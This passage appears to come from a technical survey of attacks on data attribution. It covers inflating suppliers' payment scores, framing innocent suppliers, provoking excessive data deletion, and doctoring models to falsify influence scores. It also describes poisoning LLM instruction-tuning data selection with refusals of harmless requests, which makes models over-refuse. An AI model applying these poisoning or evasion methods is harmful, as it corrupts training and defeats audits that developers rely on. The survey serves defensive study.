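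The attacker doesn't change the label because a wrong label would usually point the gradient in the wrong direction. A picture of a truck labelled "automobile" teaches the model to call trucks automobiles, so the picture tends to get a negative score on correctly labelled trucks. A wrong label is also easier to challenge, while a buyer who checks a slightly altered picture of a truck labelled "truck" finds nothing wrong with it.

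### How much the attacks earned

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the second round of training used 10,000 old examples, 100 from the attacker, and 900 new ones from other suppliers. They tested several combinations of model and attribution method on image classification and text generation.

| Change to the attacker's data | What the attacker needs | New share as a percentage of the original |
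|---|---|---|
| Shadow Attack | Similar data and surrogate models | 206–456% |
| Outlier Attack | Queries to the current model | 185% to about 640% |
| Random noise | Nothing | Close to 100% in most settings |

Wang and colleagues say the Shadow Attack inflates compensation by at least 200%, but their figures give the new share as a percentage of the old one, so 206% means the share roughly doubled. If the attacker's 100 examples originally earned an average share of 0.9%, the attacks would raise it to between 1.7% and 5.8%. Random noise had weak results, which shows that altering the data is not enough by itself.

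The evidence for text is thin. The experiment used NanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Keating and colleagues' version of NanoGPT predicts one character at a time and has about 11 million parameters, while commercial models have billions. Changing the input without changing the labels is also harder in text, because each character is both a label to predict and part of the input for later predictions.

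### Attacking memorization scores

Some proposals for pricing data avoid choosing a validation set by measuring an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. The label memorization score, which Feldman and Zhang introduced in 2020, is

$$\text{mem}(z_i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training with } z_i] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training without } z_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained classifier, $z_i$ is the image $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and the probabilities are over the random choices made during training. If models classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.65. High scorers are often atypical or difficult examples, according to *DeMem* (2024).

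*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) raises these scores by replacing an image with its pseudoinverse. A greyscale image is a table of numbers, or matrix, and every matrix has a pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse even when no true inverse exists. One way to compute it is to split the image into a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, replace each nonzero strength with its reciprocal, and swap rows and columns. Patterns with strengths of 100 and 0.1 then have strengths of 0.01 and 10, so faint details dominate the new image. The seller rescales the result to a normal brightness range and keeps the original label. For a colour image, the seller processes each colour channel separately.

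Do and colleagues chose the operation because inversion is extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. Changing the input from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the inverse from 100 to 1,000. The attack needs no surrogates or knowledge of the other data.

To measure label memorization, Do and colleagues trained 100 models for each set of scores. The table shows how much the attack raised the average score for VGG-11, an image classifier, when the seller altered 10, 100 or 1,000 training images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

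| Dataset | Average score without the attack | Added with 10 altered images | Added with 100 | Added with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The total gain grows as the seller alters more images, but the gain per image shrinks, probably because altered images resemble one another and the model can learn to classify one from the rest. On MNIST, altering 10 images adds 6.2 points in total, and altering 1,000 adds 200. Replacing images with ones from an unrelated dataset added at most 0.08 per image with the same classifier, so being out of place is not enough to give an image a high memorization score.

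The attack did little damage to the model. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 altered images lowered VGG-11's test accuracy from 76.8% to 76.4%. This drop is within the variation between trials, so a buyer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack.

Do and colleagues also tried a version for text, which replaces each token, or piece of a word, with the one at the opposite end of the model's numbered vocabulary, producing a string of unrelated tokens. On a set of news articles, altering 10 articles this way raised an easier-to-compute substitute for the memorization score from 0.04 to 0.55.

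DeepFool, which alters an image just enough to push it across a classifier's decision boundary, barely changed three substitute scores, moving them by at most 0.03 in tests with 10 images and ResNet-18. This seems to conflict with the success of the Outlier Attack, which also uses adversarial examples. Perhaps a minimal change fools the model it was designed for, but a newly trained model still recognises the image from other examples of its class. The payment rules also differ. An example can reach the top $k$ for some validation images while adding little to the model's ability to classify the example itself.

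### Limiting the score through stable training

Do and colleagues suggest protecting the scores by making training less sensitive to any single example. They call a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ stable if, for any two datasets $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ that differ in one example and any set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{z}) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{z}') \in R] + \delta.$$

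This is the definition of differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. When $\delta$ is zero, no memorization score can exceed $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, however the seller alters the image. The limit is 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.46 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.99 for $\varepsilon = 5$, so only strict settings offer much protection. But strict settings also reduce the differences between the scores of unaltered images. Unaltered CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.23 in the experiment above, so a limit of 0.05 would leave little to base prices on.

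Do and colleagues also interpret a theorem as showing that any sufficiently accurate training procedure must give high memorization scores to some inputs. The proof constructs one stable procedure that has low memorization scores and sometimes produces inaccurate answers, but this does not rule out a different procedure that is accurate and has low scores. The evidence for the pseudoinverse attack is therefore experimental.

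### High scores for poisoned text

Inflating scores also helps a poisoner when the developer trains only on high-scoring data. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, using language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The poisons were refusals of harmless requests and made up 9–10% of the available data. The developer used LESS to select the top 15% for fine-tuning.

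For each instruction, the attacker generated several refusals in the style of high-ranking examples, scored them with a copy of the selector, and submitted the highest-scoring one. This needs no gradient ascent. If the candidates' scores are normally distributed, the highest of eight averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

Without this step, poisons were already about 1.9 times as common in the selected data as in the full dataset. With it, they were 5.2 times as common for one model and 5.7 times for the other, so roughly half of the selected data was poison. Choosing the same amount of data at random reduced the ratio to 1.1 and the rate of refusals from 19% to 1%.

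Ignoring gradient length, as LESS does by comparing gradient directions, removes one easy way to inflate scores but does not prevent inflation. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that shorter texts tend to score higher, whatever their merit, when a method averages gradients over a text's tokens and then takes dot products. A supplier could exploit this by trimming documents. If the method sums the gradients instead, texts with unusually large gradients can dominate the scores, a problem that Keating and colleagues trace to earlier work on language models.

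### Filtering outliers

A buyer could try to remove outliers before calculating payments. Pseudoinverse images look nothing like ordinary photographs, so a person could reject them at a glance. Do and colleagues reply that manual inspection does not scale and that some images that look meaningless to people can help a model learn. Scale would be less of a problem if software could recognise the distortion, but they did not test a filter that does this. A filter based on appearance would probably still miss the much smaller changes made by the Outlier Attack.

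A filter based on the model's loss would be more likely to catch those changes, since the attack is designed to raise the loss. But a buyer who already has a model often wants examples the model gets wrong, because the model can learn something new from them. The attacker could also stop altering an input just before its loss reached the filter's cut-off.

Another option is to remove examples with high self-influence, meaning those that most influence their own loss. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) found that the top 20% of examples ranked by self-influence contained 94.1% of those with corrupted labels. Attackers who keep correct labels may be harder to find. Even if the filter caught all of the attacker's examples, the buyer in Wang and colleagues' set-up would discard at least 21 honest examples for each of the attacker's, because the top 20% of 11,000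 examples is 2,200, of which at most 100 could belong to the attacker.

Those honest examples may be among the most valuable. A photograph of a rare bird scores high because the model has few other images from which to learn to recognise that species. Do and colleagues cite work by Feldman showing that a model may need to fit such rare examples to perform well on new data. A filter that uses only the score cannot distinguish the photograph of the rare bird from an altered photograph of a sparrow.

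Li, Li and Chen also offer a guarantee that rankings are stable. They could certify the order of 68.7% of pairs in a CIFAR-10 ranking when they measured changes in the data relative to the natural spread of the model's features, but none when they used ordinary distance. Their guarantee assumes that the scored example stays fixed while the data around it changes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the scored example itself.

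Ren and colleagues get better results by combining two selectors that tend to disagree. The developer scores each example by the worse of its two ranks and keeps the examples that score best. They tested this on poisons containing false facts or insecure code, with a first selector based on quality ratings. With that selector alone, the false facts were 3.6 times as common in the selected data as in the full dataset, and the insecure code was 6.7 times as common. The combined ranking reduced these ratios to 0.67 and zero. In the two tests, it kept 96.2% and 89.5% of the high-value clean data that the first selector would have chosen, while using only the second selector kept 51.4% and 60.1%.

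The attacker could still look for data that both selectors rank highly. When Ren and colleagues let the attacker choose among candidates using the combined ranking, the selector still picked no insecure code, and false facts remained less common in the selected data than in the full dataset. They did not let the attacker write new candidates aimed at both selectors, which would be a harder test. They also propose flagging suppliers whose data is selected far more often than expected by chance, but this also flags honest suppliers of unusually good data.

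A buyer could instead deduct money for negative scores. In the one-parameter model, the example at 100 would then lose about as much on the validation example at −3 as it earned on the one at 3. This would remove much of the reward for being an outlier in any direction. It would help less against the Shadow Attack, which already aims to raise the total score across a validation set.

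## Framing clean data and provoking its removal

A saboteur who frames clean data may only want to fill the top of the attribution ranking with innocent examples, to waste the investigator's time or hide real poisons. They may instead want the defender to delete enough clean data to make the model worse, or to blame a particular supplier for a failure.

An attacker can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. An investigator who finds five innocent photographs at the top of an attribution list may move on without acting on them. A defender who deletes 3,000 images from 1,000 suppliers damages the model without singling anyone out, while a supplier might lose a contract over one suspicious image.

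### Making the defender delete too much

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed an attack on their own clean-up loop, which repeatedly deletes the training examples with the highest GAS scores for a suspected target and retrains the model until its answer changes. This stopping rule makes sense when the original answer is wrong, but the attack gives the loop an input that the model already classifies correctly.

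The experiment used the backdoor that makes a classifier label automobiles as dogs. Of the 10,000 training images, 150 were planted automobiles with the trigger and the label "dog". The saboteur keeps this training set and changes only the test input:

1. The saboteur adds the trigger to a photograph of a dog. The model already labels the photograph "dog", and the trigger makes it more confident.
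2. The defender scans test inputs for likely targets. The planted images strongly support the label "dog" for anything with the trigger, so the scan may report the photograph as a target.
3. The loop deletes most of the planted images. This would be enough to correct the label of an automobile with the trigger, but the dog still looks like a dog, so the answer stays the same.
4. The loop moves on to clean images that support the answer, which are presumably mostly dogs. It stops when the model has lost so many of them that it calls the dog an automobile.

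The table compares this attack with the original one, in which the trigger appears on an automobile.

| Trigger | Test photograph | Planted images deleted | Clean images deleted | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | Automobile | 47.2% | 0% | None |
| One pixel | Dog | 94.0% | 45.8% | −14.8 points |
| Four pixels | Automobile | 67.6% | 0% | None |
| Four pixels | Dog | 99.3% | 51.3% | −20.9 points |
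| Faint noise | Automobile | 67.9% | Below 0.01% | −0.1 points |
| Faint noise | Dog | 98.6% | 34.4% | −11.8 points |

The variant of GAS that normalises each layer separately did somewhat better in most cases. It deleted 28% to 45% of the clean images, and accuracy fell by 6 to 15 points.

With the four-pixel trigger, 150 planted images led the loop to delete about 5,000 clean ones, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 78.0%. If half of the test images are dogs and all the new mistakes are on dogs, the error rate on dogs rose by about 42 percentage points. The saboteur loses nearly all of the backdoor, but had planted it only to provoke the deletions.

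These percentages are rough because Hammoudeh and Lowd used a shortcut, as the full loop would have taken too long. They computed the scores once and searched down the ranking, doubling the number of deletions each time. They think this may understate the damage, since the shortcut deleted slightly less clean data than the full loop when they tried it on the original attack. But it could also overstate the damage, because if deleting 2,560 images is not enough and the search stops at 5,120, the search may have deleted almost twice as many as necessary.

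The attack also works only if the scan mistakes the dog for a target, which happened 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. A saboteur can keep trying with different photographs. If the attempts were independent, ten photographs would give a 40% to 89% chance of at least one success. Raising the scan's threshold would not reliably prevent this, because some dogs with the trigger scored as more suspicious than the automobiles.

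### Limiting the clean-up

Hammoudeh and Lowd's limit on deletions, beyond which a person examines the case, could apply to the number of deleted examples or to the rise in loss on held-out data. The defender could base it on the largest share of the training set that an attacker might control. A limit of 5% would have allowed the deletion of all 150 planted images but prevented most of the damage in this experiment. The limit should apply to all incidents together, because otherwise a saboteur could submit ten photographs and have the loop delete 4% of the data for each.

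A simpler remedy is to have a person check the suspected target's true label before the clean-up starts. Anyone who looks at the photograph will see that "dog" is correct and nothing needs repair.

However, this check would not stop a saboteur who submits a real mistake. All classifiers make mistakes, and a user can cause more by slightly altering an image. The person checking the label would confirm that the model was wrong, and the loop would then delete clean examples that supported the wrong answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this version of the attack. It might do less damage, since models make many mistakes by a narrow margin that a few deletions could reverse, but reversing a confident mistake could require many more.

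The loop could also stop early, deleting only examples with sufficiently unusual scores, even if the model's answer has not changed. In the dog example, it would then remove mainly the planted images, but it would no longer be guaranteed to correct the suspected target. For a single input that the model gets wrong, Hammoudeh and Lowd mention an even simpler repair, storing the right answer in a lookup table and deleting nothing, though this would not remove a backdoor.

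### Changing the test input to change the ranking

The planted images in the over-deletion attack were scored accurately, because they did support the label "dog". A saboteur can also alter a test input so that different clean examples appear responsible, without planting anything in the training set. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated this for influence functions in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). They looked for barely visible changes to a photograph that would keep its predicted label but lower the scores of its three most influential training images.

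A single step was enough. In the influence-function formula, only the test gradient depends on the test image $x_t$, and everything else stays fixed. The attacker can therefore calculate how the sum of the three scores would respond to a small change in each pixel. They then change every pixel value by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in whichever direction lowers the sum:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{IF}(z_{(i)}, x_t)\right).$$

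Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $z_{(i)}$ is the training image with the $i$-th highest influence. If the scores varied linearly with the pixels, no other change within the same limit would lower the sum further.

Ghorbani and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers. The retrained model classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. They then altered 200 test photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8 (image files usually store values from 0 to 255). On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes had a much smaller effect, leaving an average rank correlation of 0.8 even at a size of about 10.

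For one photograph of a sunflower, the most influential training images originally showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the change, they showed pink and red roses, although the network had become more confident that the photograph was of a sunflower.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose the last layer receives two features and its output is twice the first one. The second feature varies little in the training data, so the Hessian is 1 for the first feature and 0.001 for the second, with no interaction between them. If two training examples have the same label and the same loss, their scores are proportional to

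$$\phi_t^{\top} H^{-1} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_t$ and $\phi_i$ are the features of the test input and the training example. Let training example A have features (1, −0.1) and B have features (1, 0.1).

For a test input with features (1, −0.02), A scores 1 + 2 = 3 and B scores 1 − 2 = −1. If the attacker changes the features to (1, 0.02), the two scores swap. The output is 2 both times because it doesn't depend on the second feature. The inverse Hessian multiplies that feature by 1,000, so a tiny change in it reverses the ranking.

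GAS doesn't use an inverse Hessian. It would also swap A and B in this example, but their scores would be 0.997 and 0.993, so the swap would matter little in a ranking that included less similar examples. This suggests that GAS may be harder to manipulate this way, though a small change to an image could still change the direction of a deep network's gradients in other ways.

Ghorbani and colleagues consider the changed influence-function rankings correct, because the altered image is a different input and the network responds to it differently. A more accurate attribution method would therefore not solve the problem. They also found that the direction in which the scores change fastest is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, with angles mostly between 75 and 105 degrees. An attacker can therefore change the scores a lot with little effect on the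 prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest rounding inputs to a few fixed levels or training networks to respond more smoothly, but they did not test these defences.

The experiment did not test framing. It lowered the scores of three training images without choosing which images would replace them, and it used photographs that the network classified correctly, which a defender would normally have no reason to investigate. To frame a supplier, an attacker would raise the scores of that supplier's examples while making the network misclassify the input. The perpendicular directions suggest that these two goals need not conflict, but this needs to be tested. The attacker would also need to know the model and the supplier's data, or have good substitutes for them.

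No later published work seems to test this attack against TracIn, TRAK or GAS. The certified bounds on influence that Li, Li and Chen derive do not apply to it, because they cover changes in the training data, not in the test input.

### Blaming a particular supplier

Some methods score data owners instead of individual examples. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) gives each owner the average of only the $k$ highest GAS scores in their dataset, so that a few poisons aren't averaged out by thousands of clean examples. But this also makes framing easier. If $k$ is 10, a saboteur who wants to frame the owner of 5,000 images has to raise the scores of only 10 of them.

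Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations could have legal consequences for innocent data owners. They set the accusation threshold by training clean models and measuring the scores for ordinary mistakes, allowing a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate does not apply to mistakes that someone chose or designed to incriminate an owner.

They acknowledge this threat but assume that the people who report mistakes are honest. If this assumption fails, they suggest adding cryptographic commitments, which tie a person to a piece of data without revealing it. A commitment could prove that the model received the reported input, but it could not show whether the person had altered the image before submitting it.

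Innocent suppliers can also look guilty when nobody has attacked the scores. Jia and colleagues study models trained by many clients that keep their data private and send only model updates to a server. If an attack makes the model misclassify an input as a cucumber, a client with many honest pictures of cucumbers may have as much influence on the mistake as a malicious client. They therefore also score each client's influence on a different input labeled "cucumber", which can be a random image. The honest client should have high influence on both inputs, and the malicious client mainly on the first.

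The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats any group with a positive average first score as suspect. For each suspect group, it divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first scores. It then flags every group whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined.

This rule always flags at least one suspect group, because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios. For example, if two innocent groups have first scores that add up to 10 each and second scores that add up to 9 and 7, their ratios are 0.9 and 0.7. The combined ratio is 0.8, so the method flags the second group. Jia and colleagues assume that the input is a genuine attack target and describe a separate way to check this. A saboteur who gets an ordinary mistake past that check can therefore cause an innocent group to be flagged.

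The saboteur may even be able to choose which client to frame. For example, one hospital's scanner might leave a faint mark in the corner of every image. That hospital's data may then strongly influence the model's answer for a misclassified scan with the same mark, but have little influence on its answer for a random image. The method uses this pattern to identify malicious clients.

No published experiment appears to have framed a supplier chosen in advance. Such an experiment would need to raise that supplier's score above the threshold for an accusation and check that the attack still worked after the defender retrained the model. The over-deletion attack removed whichever clean images the loop reached next, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not choose which images would rank highest.

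### Why the saboteur's point of access matters

Attackers usually can't change other people's scores much by altering their own data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* proves that, for a smooth loss with a single minimum, altering one of $n$ training examples changes anyone else's influence-function score by at most order $1/n$.

The theorem assumes that the test input and everyone else's data stay the same. The one-parameter model used earlier shows why this matters. Its parameter $\theta$ is the average of the training data, and the influence of a training example $x$ on a test example $v$ is $(\theta - v)(\theta - x)$. Suppose 11,000 training examples average 0, the test example is 3, and an honest supplier's example is −1.

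| What the saboteur changes | Honest example's score after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 |
| One of their own examples, raised by 1 | −3.0002 |
| 100 of their own examples, each raised by 1 | −3.018 |
| The test example, from 3 to −3 | 3 |
| The honest example, from −1 to 5 | About 15 |

An attacker who alters 100 of their own examples barely changes the honest example's score. Choosing a different test example reverses the score's sign, and altering the honest example itself makes the score large. Both changes enter the formula directly, so a larger training set does not protect against them.

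The theorem offers limited protection even against a saboteur who can alter only their own data. Deep networks do not generally meet its conditions, and an attacker with a large share of the data can move the parameters much further. Small changes in scores can also reorder examples that were almost tied. If 100 poisoned examples drop from the top of a ranking to the bottom, every clean example below them rises 100 places, even if its score hardly changes.

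An attacker's data can also make clean data a genuine part of the cause of a model's behavior, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German answers. The clean lists in that experiment could correctly receive a high score, but the score would not show that their supplier had done anything wrong.

A saboteur could produce stronger evidence against someone by altering their data before the developer collects it, for example by taking control of a website from which the developer downloads images. Koh and Liang used influence functions to calculate how to alter a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image, and repeated this for 100 small steps. The altered images looked the same to a person but could make the model misclassify the test image. In some cases, changes to one training image flipped several test predictions.

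Koh and Liang studied poisoning, not framing. But if a saboteur altered an innocent supplier's image this way, the image really would cause the mistake, and an accurate attribution method would lead the investigator to the wrong person. The supplier would need other evidence to clear their name, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the original image, published before the developer collected the data. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel would almost certainly produce a different code.

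## Changing the model so that honest calculations give false scores

Whoever trains the model can change its attribution scores without altering the training data, the test inputs or the attribution formula. Influence functions depend on the model's parameters, so an honest calculation on a doctored model can produce the scores the trainer wants. A contractor who trains models for a data buyer could do this in return for a share of a supplier's payment.

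Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed how to find a model for which honest calculations give false scores. They published the work in 2026 as *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*. Their method can also be used with data that nobody can alter, such as DNA records, unlike the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, which alter the supplier's examples.

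### Searching for a model with the right scores

Test accuracy depends only on which class the model picks for each input. Influence scores depend on the gradients and curvature of the loss, which can shift even when no prediction changes. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate but rank the training data differently.

The attacker starts from honestly trained parameters $\theta$ and looks for new parameters $\theta'$ that solve

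$$\min_{\theta'}\; -\text{IF}_{\theta'}(z_c) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S}\text{IF}_{\theta'}(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \le C.$$

Here $z_c$ is the training example the attacker wants to promote, and $\text{IF}_{\theta'}(z)$ is the total influence of example $z$ on the test set, computed with the new parameters $\theta'$. $S$ contains every training example that currently scores higher than $z_c$. The first term raises the score of $z_c$, and the second lowers the average score of the examples in $S$. The radius $C$ keeps the new model close to the honest one, which limits the loss of accuracy.

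The 2024 paper defines influence with the opposite sign, but its scoring algorithm leaves out the minus sign. It is therefore unclear whether the experiments promoted helpful or harmful examples, though the search works the same way for both.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The attacker uses gradient descent, which requires the slope of the objective with respect to every parameter. The inverse Hessian makes these slopes hard to compute. The largest model in the experiments had about 206,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 43 billion entries and would fill about 170 gigabytes at four bytes each. Attribution software avoids storing the Hessian by using many small steps to approximate the product of its inverse and a list of numbers. But ordinary software for computing slopes would have to keep the results of all those steps in memory.

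Yadav and colleagues rewrite the objective in two stages. They first replace it with a weighted sum of scores that has the same gradient at the current parameters. The chosen example has weight −1, each example in $S$ has weight $1/|S|$, and the rest have weight 0. All the scores use the same test gradient and Hessian, so the sum reduces to a single product, $a^{\top} H^{-1} b$, where $a$ is the gradient of the total test loss and $b$ is the weighted sum of the training gradients.

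The second stage removes the inverse. For a single number $h$, the slope of $1/h$ is $-1/h^2$, and a similar rule holds for matrices. The attacker computes $p = H^{-1}a$ and $q = H^{-1}b$, holds both fixed, and differentiates

$$a^{\top} q + p^{\top} b - p^{\top} H q.$$

At the current parameters, this expression has the same value and gradient as $a^{\top} H^{-1} b$. The last term needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which standard software can compute without building the full Hessian. The attacker takes a step, recomputes $p$ and $q$, and repeats.

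The rewrite cut memory use from 8 to 1.7 gigabytes for a model with 5,000 parameters. The model with 206,000 parameters, which previously did not fit on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, needed 7 gigabytes after the rewrite.

### How often the attack worked

Yadav and colleagues tested linear classifiers on inputs from ResNet50, a pretrained image network that turns each photograph into 2,048 features. For each dataset, they picked 50 training images at random and ran a separate attack on each, trying to move it to first place in the ranking.

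| Dataset | Training images | Honest model's accuracy | Reached first place, at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Reached first place, no limit | Accuracy lost with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Losing three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 would mean nearly 30% more mistakes. But a buyer who sees only the doctored model has no unaltered one to compare it with, and may assume that 87% accuracy is the best this kind of classifier can do.

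The attack succeeded more often when the attacker lowered the competing scores as well as raising the chosen image's own score. Raising only the chosen image's score put it in the top ten for 44%, 64% and 52% of images on the three datasets, again with at most 3 points of accuracy lost. With the full objective and a single starting point for the search, these rates rose to 60%, 88% and 74%. Starting from several random points near the honest model helped mainly when the attacker could lose more accuracy.

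Giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place. The low-loss penalty may explain this, since the extra weight makes the model fit the image better and so lowers its loss. Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to promote, because extreme scores are more sensitive to the model's parameters. A supplier's lowest-ranked image may therefore be a better candidate for fraud than one ranked near the middle.

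The attacker in these experiments knew the test images used for scoring. When Yadav and colleagues recomputed the scores on images the attacker had not seen, the promoted examples fell in the ranking, though more of them stayed within the top $k$ when $k$ was larger. A secret test set therefore gives less protection to a buyer who pays for many top-ranked examples than to one who pays only for the highest-ranked example.

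### Examples that no model can promote

Some attacks failed even when the attacker could choose parameters far from the honest model's. Yadav and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression and any $k$, some datasets contain an example that no choice of parameters can bring into the top $k$.

A version of their construction with one feature shows why. Suppose the test set contains one example, with feature 1 and label +1. The training set contains an identical copy and an opposing example, with feature −1 and the same label. If the model's single weight is $\theta$, the influence function gives

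$$\text{copy: } \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\theta}, \qquad \text{opposing example: } -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The copy's score is always positive and the opposing example's is always negative, so the opposing example can never rank first. Adding more copies of the test example keeps it out of the top $k$. (With the sign in the paper's definition, the copy is the one that cannot rise.)

In two-class logistic regression, an example's gradient always lies along its own features, and the parameters determine only its length. The inverse Hessian can change the angle between two gradients, but it cannot make examples with exactly opposite gradients support each other. Real photographs rarely have exactly opposite features, so the theorem does not prove that the failures on image data were unavoidable. The search may have stopped at a poor solution.

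### Multiplying every weight by a constant

An attacker who only wants to distort the scores, without promoting a particular example, can multiply all the weights of a two-class linear classifier by the same positive number. The classifier picks a class by the sign of a weighted sum, so its predictions stay the same.

The scores change because the gradients change. For example, suppose a logistic regression model correctly classifies two training examples, with weighted sums of 1 and 3. The gradient's length is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, which is 0.269 for the first example and 0.047 for the second, a ratio of about 6. Tripling the weights changes the sums to 3 and 9 and the ratio to about 384. The Hessian also changes. A buyer who checked the model's confidence could notice the attack, since the probability of the correct label for the first example rises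 from 0.73 to 0.95.

Yadav and colleagues used this trick to sabotage a method by Li and Liu for making classifiers fairer. The method trains a base model, uses influence scores to estimate how each training example affects fairness and accuracy, and reweights the data accordingly. It then trains a new model on the reweighted data. The attacker changes only the base model.

The fairness measure was the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. In Adult, a dataset used to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year, 31.2% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much. A classifier that reproduced these rates would have a gap of 19.9 percentage points.

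Scaling the base model made the final model less fair on Adult and two other datasets, about credit risk and rearrest, while its accuracy stayed about the same. The fairness gap grew by up to 16 points. It did not grow steadily with the scaling factor, but an attacker can try many factors and keep the one that produces the largest gap.

### Whether a trainer could hide a poison this way

Yadav and colleagues raised scores used to set payments and distorted a fairness method. They did not try to hide poisoned examples, so that use is inferred from their method. A trainer could reverse the objective to lower the poisoned examples' scores and raise those of clean examples, while adding a term that keeps the backdoor working. Because the trainer knows the trigger, they could prepare for the inputs an investigator is likely to examine.

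In the one-feature example, a poison that is a mislabelled copy of the target has the copy's score, $\frac{1}{2}e^{-\theta}$, if the investigator uses the label the model gave. No parameters can make this score negative, but at $\theta = 5$ it is only 0.003, so many clean examples might rank higher.

An investigator who retrains the model on the same data would avoid the manipulation. Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-up loop retrains the model after its first round of deletions, but by then it may have deleted the wrong examples.

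A dishonest trainer also needs poisoned examples less than other attackers do, because they can build a backdoor directly into the parameters and leave the supplied data clean. They would then have more reason to frame a supplier than to hide a poisoned example.

### Exposing invented scores

A dishonest trainer could make up the scores instead of changing the model. Yadav and colleagues argue that an auditor who has the model and can request scores for chosen test inputs could detect this without seeing the training data.

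For a fixed model, each training example's influence is a linear function of the test gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a training example scores 3 on a test input with gradient (1, 0) and −1 on one with gradient (0, 1). Its score on a test input with gradient (2, 1) must be 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and any other answer shows that the trainer did not report honest scores. In general, the auditor gets scores for enough test inputs that their gradients span the parameter space, uses them to predict the scores for further inputs, and compares these predictions with what the trainer reports. This is a rank check, because honest scores form a table whose rank cannot exceed the number of parameters.

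The check requires about as many test inputs as the model has parameters. That is roughly 20,000 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and the check would be infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. Real scores also contain approximation errors, so the auditor would have to tolerate small mismatches.

The check catches arbitrary numbers, but a trainer could pass it by multiplying all of a supplier's scores by the same factor. If the trainer doubles the supplier's score on every test input, the doubled scores are still linear in the test gradient. Scaling the scores this way may be easier than manipulating the model.

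### Checking that the model is at a minimum

Influence functions assume that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the average training gradient is zero. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking this. If the loss has only one minimum, any doctored model has a nonzero average gradient, which an auditor with access to the training data can measure. The base models in the fairness experiments were trained with a penalty on large weights, which ensures a single minimum, so the check should catch the scaling attack there.

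An auditor without the data can run a related test by adding up the influence scores for any test input across the whole training set. The total must be zero if the model is at a minimum of an unpenalised loss, because the training gradients cancel out there.

Honestly trained models can fail these checks too. A linear classifier with 2,048 features can probably classify all 3,680 training images in the pet dataset correctly. If it does, and training doesn't penalize large weights, scaling up the weights always lowers the training loss. The loss then has no minimum, so even an honest trainer has to stop at a point that isn't one.

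Deep networks can have many minima, so a trainer could train honestly with 20 random seeds and deliver the model with the most profitable scores. If a data supplier had an independent 10% chance of a high payment in each run, the chance of a high payment in at least one of the 20 runs would be 88%.

### Proving that training was honest

Yadav and colleagues' other suggested defence is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the training data, then proves that running the agreed algorithm on that data produced the delivered model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this for neural networks.

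Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the computing resources that several such systems need. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the resources needed for language models by training only a small set of added parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe VeriLoRA, which takes the same approach with larger models.

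| System | Model | Time to prove one training step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds | 102 days |
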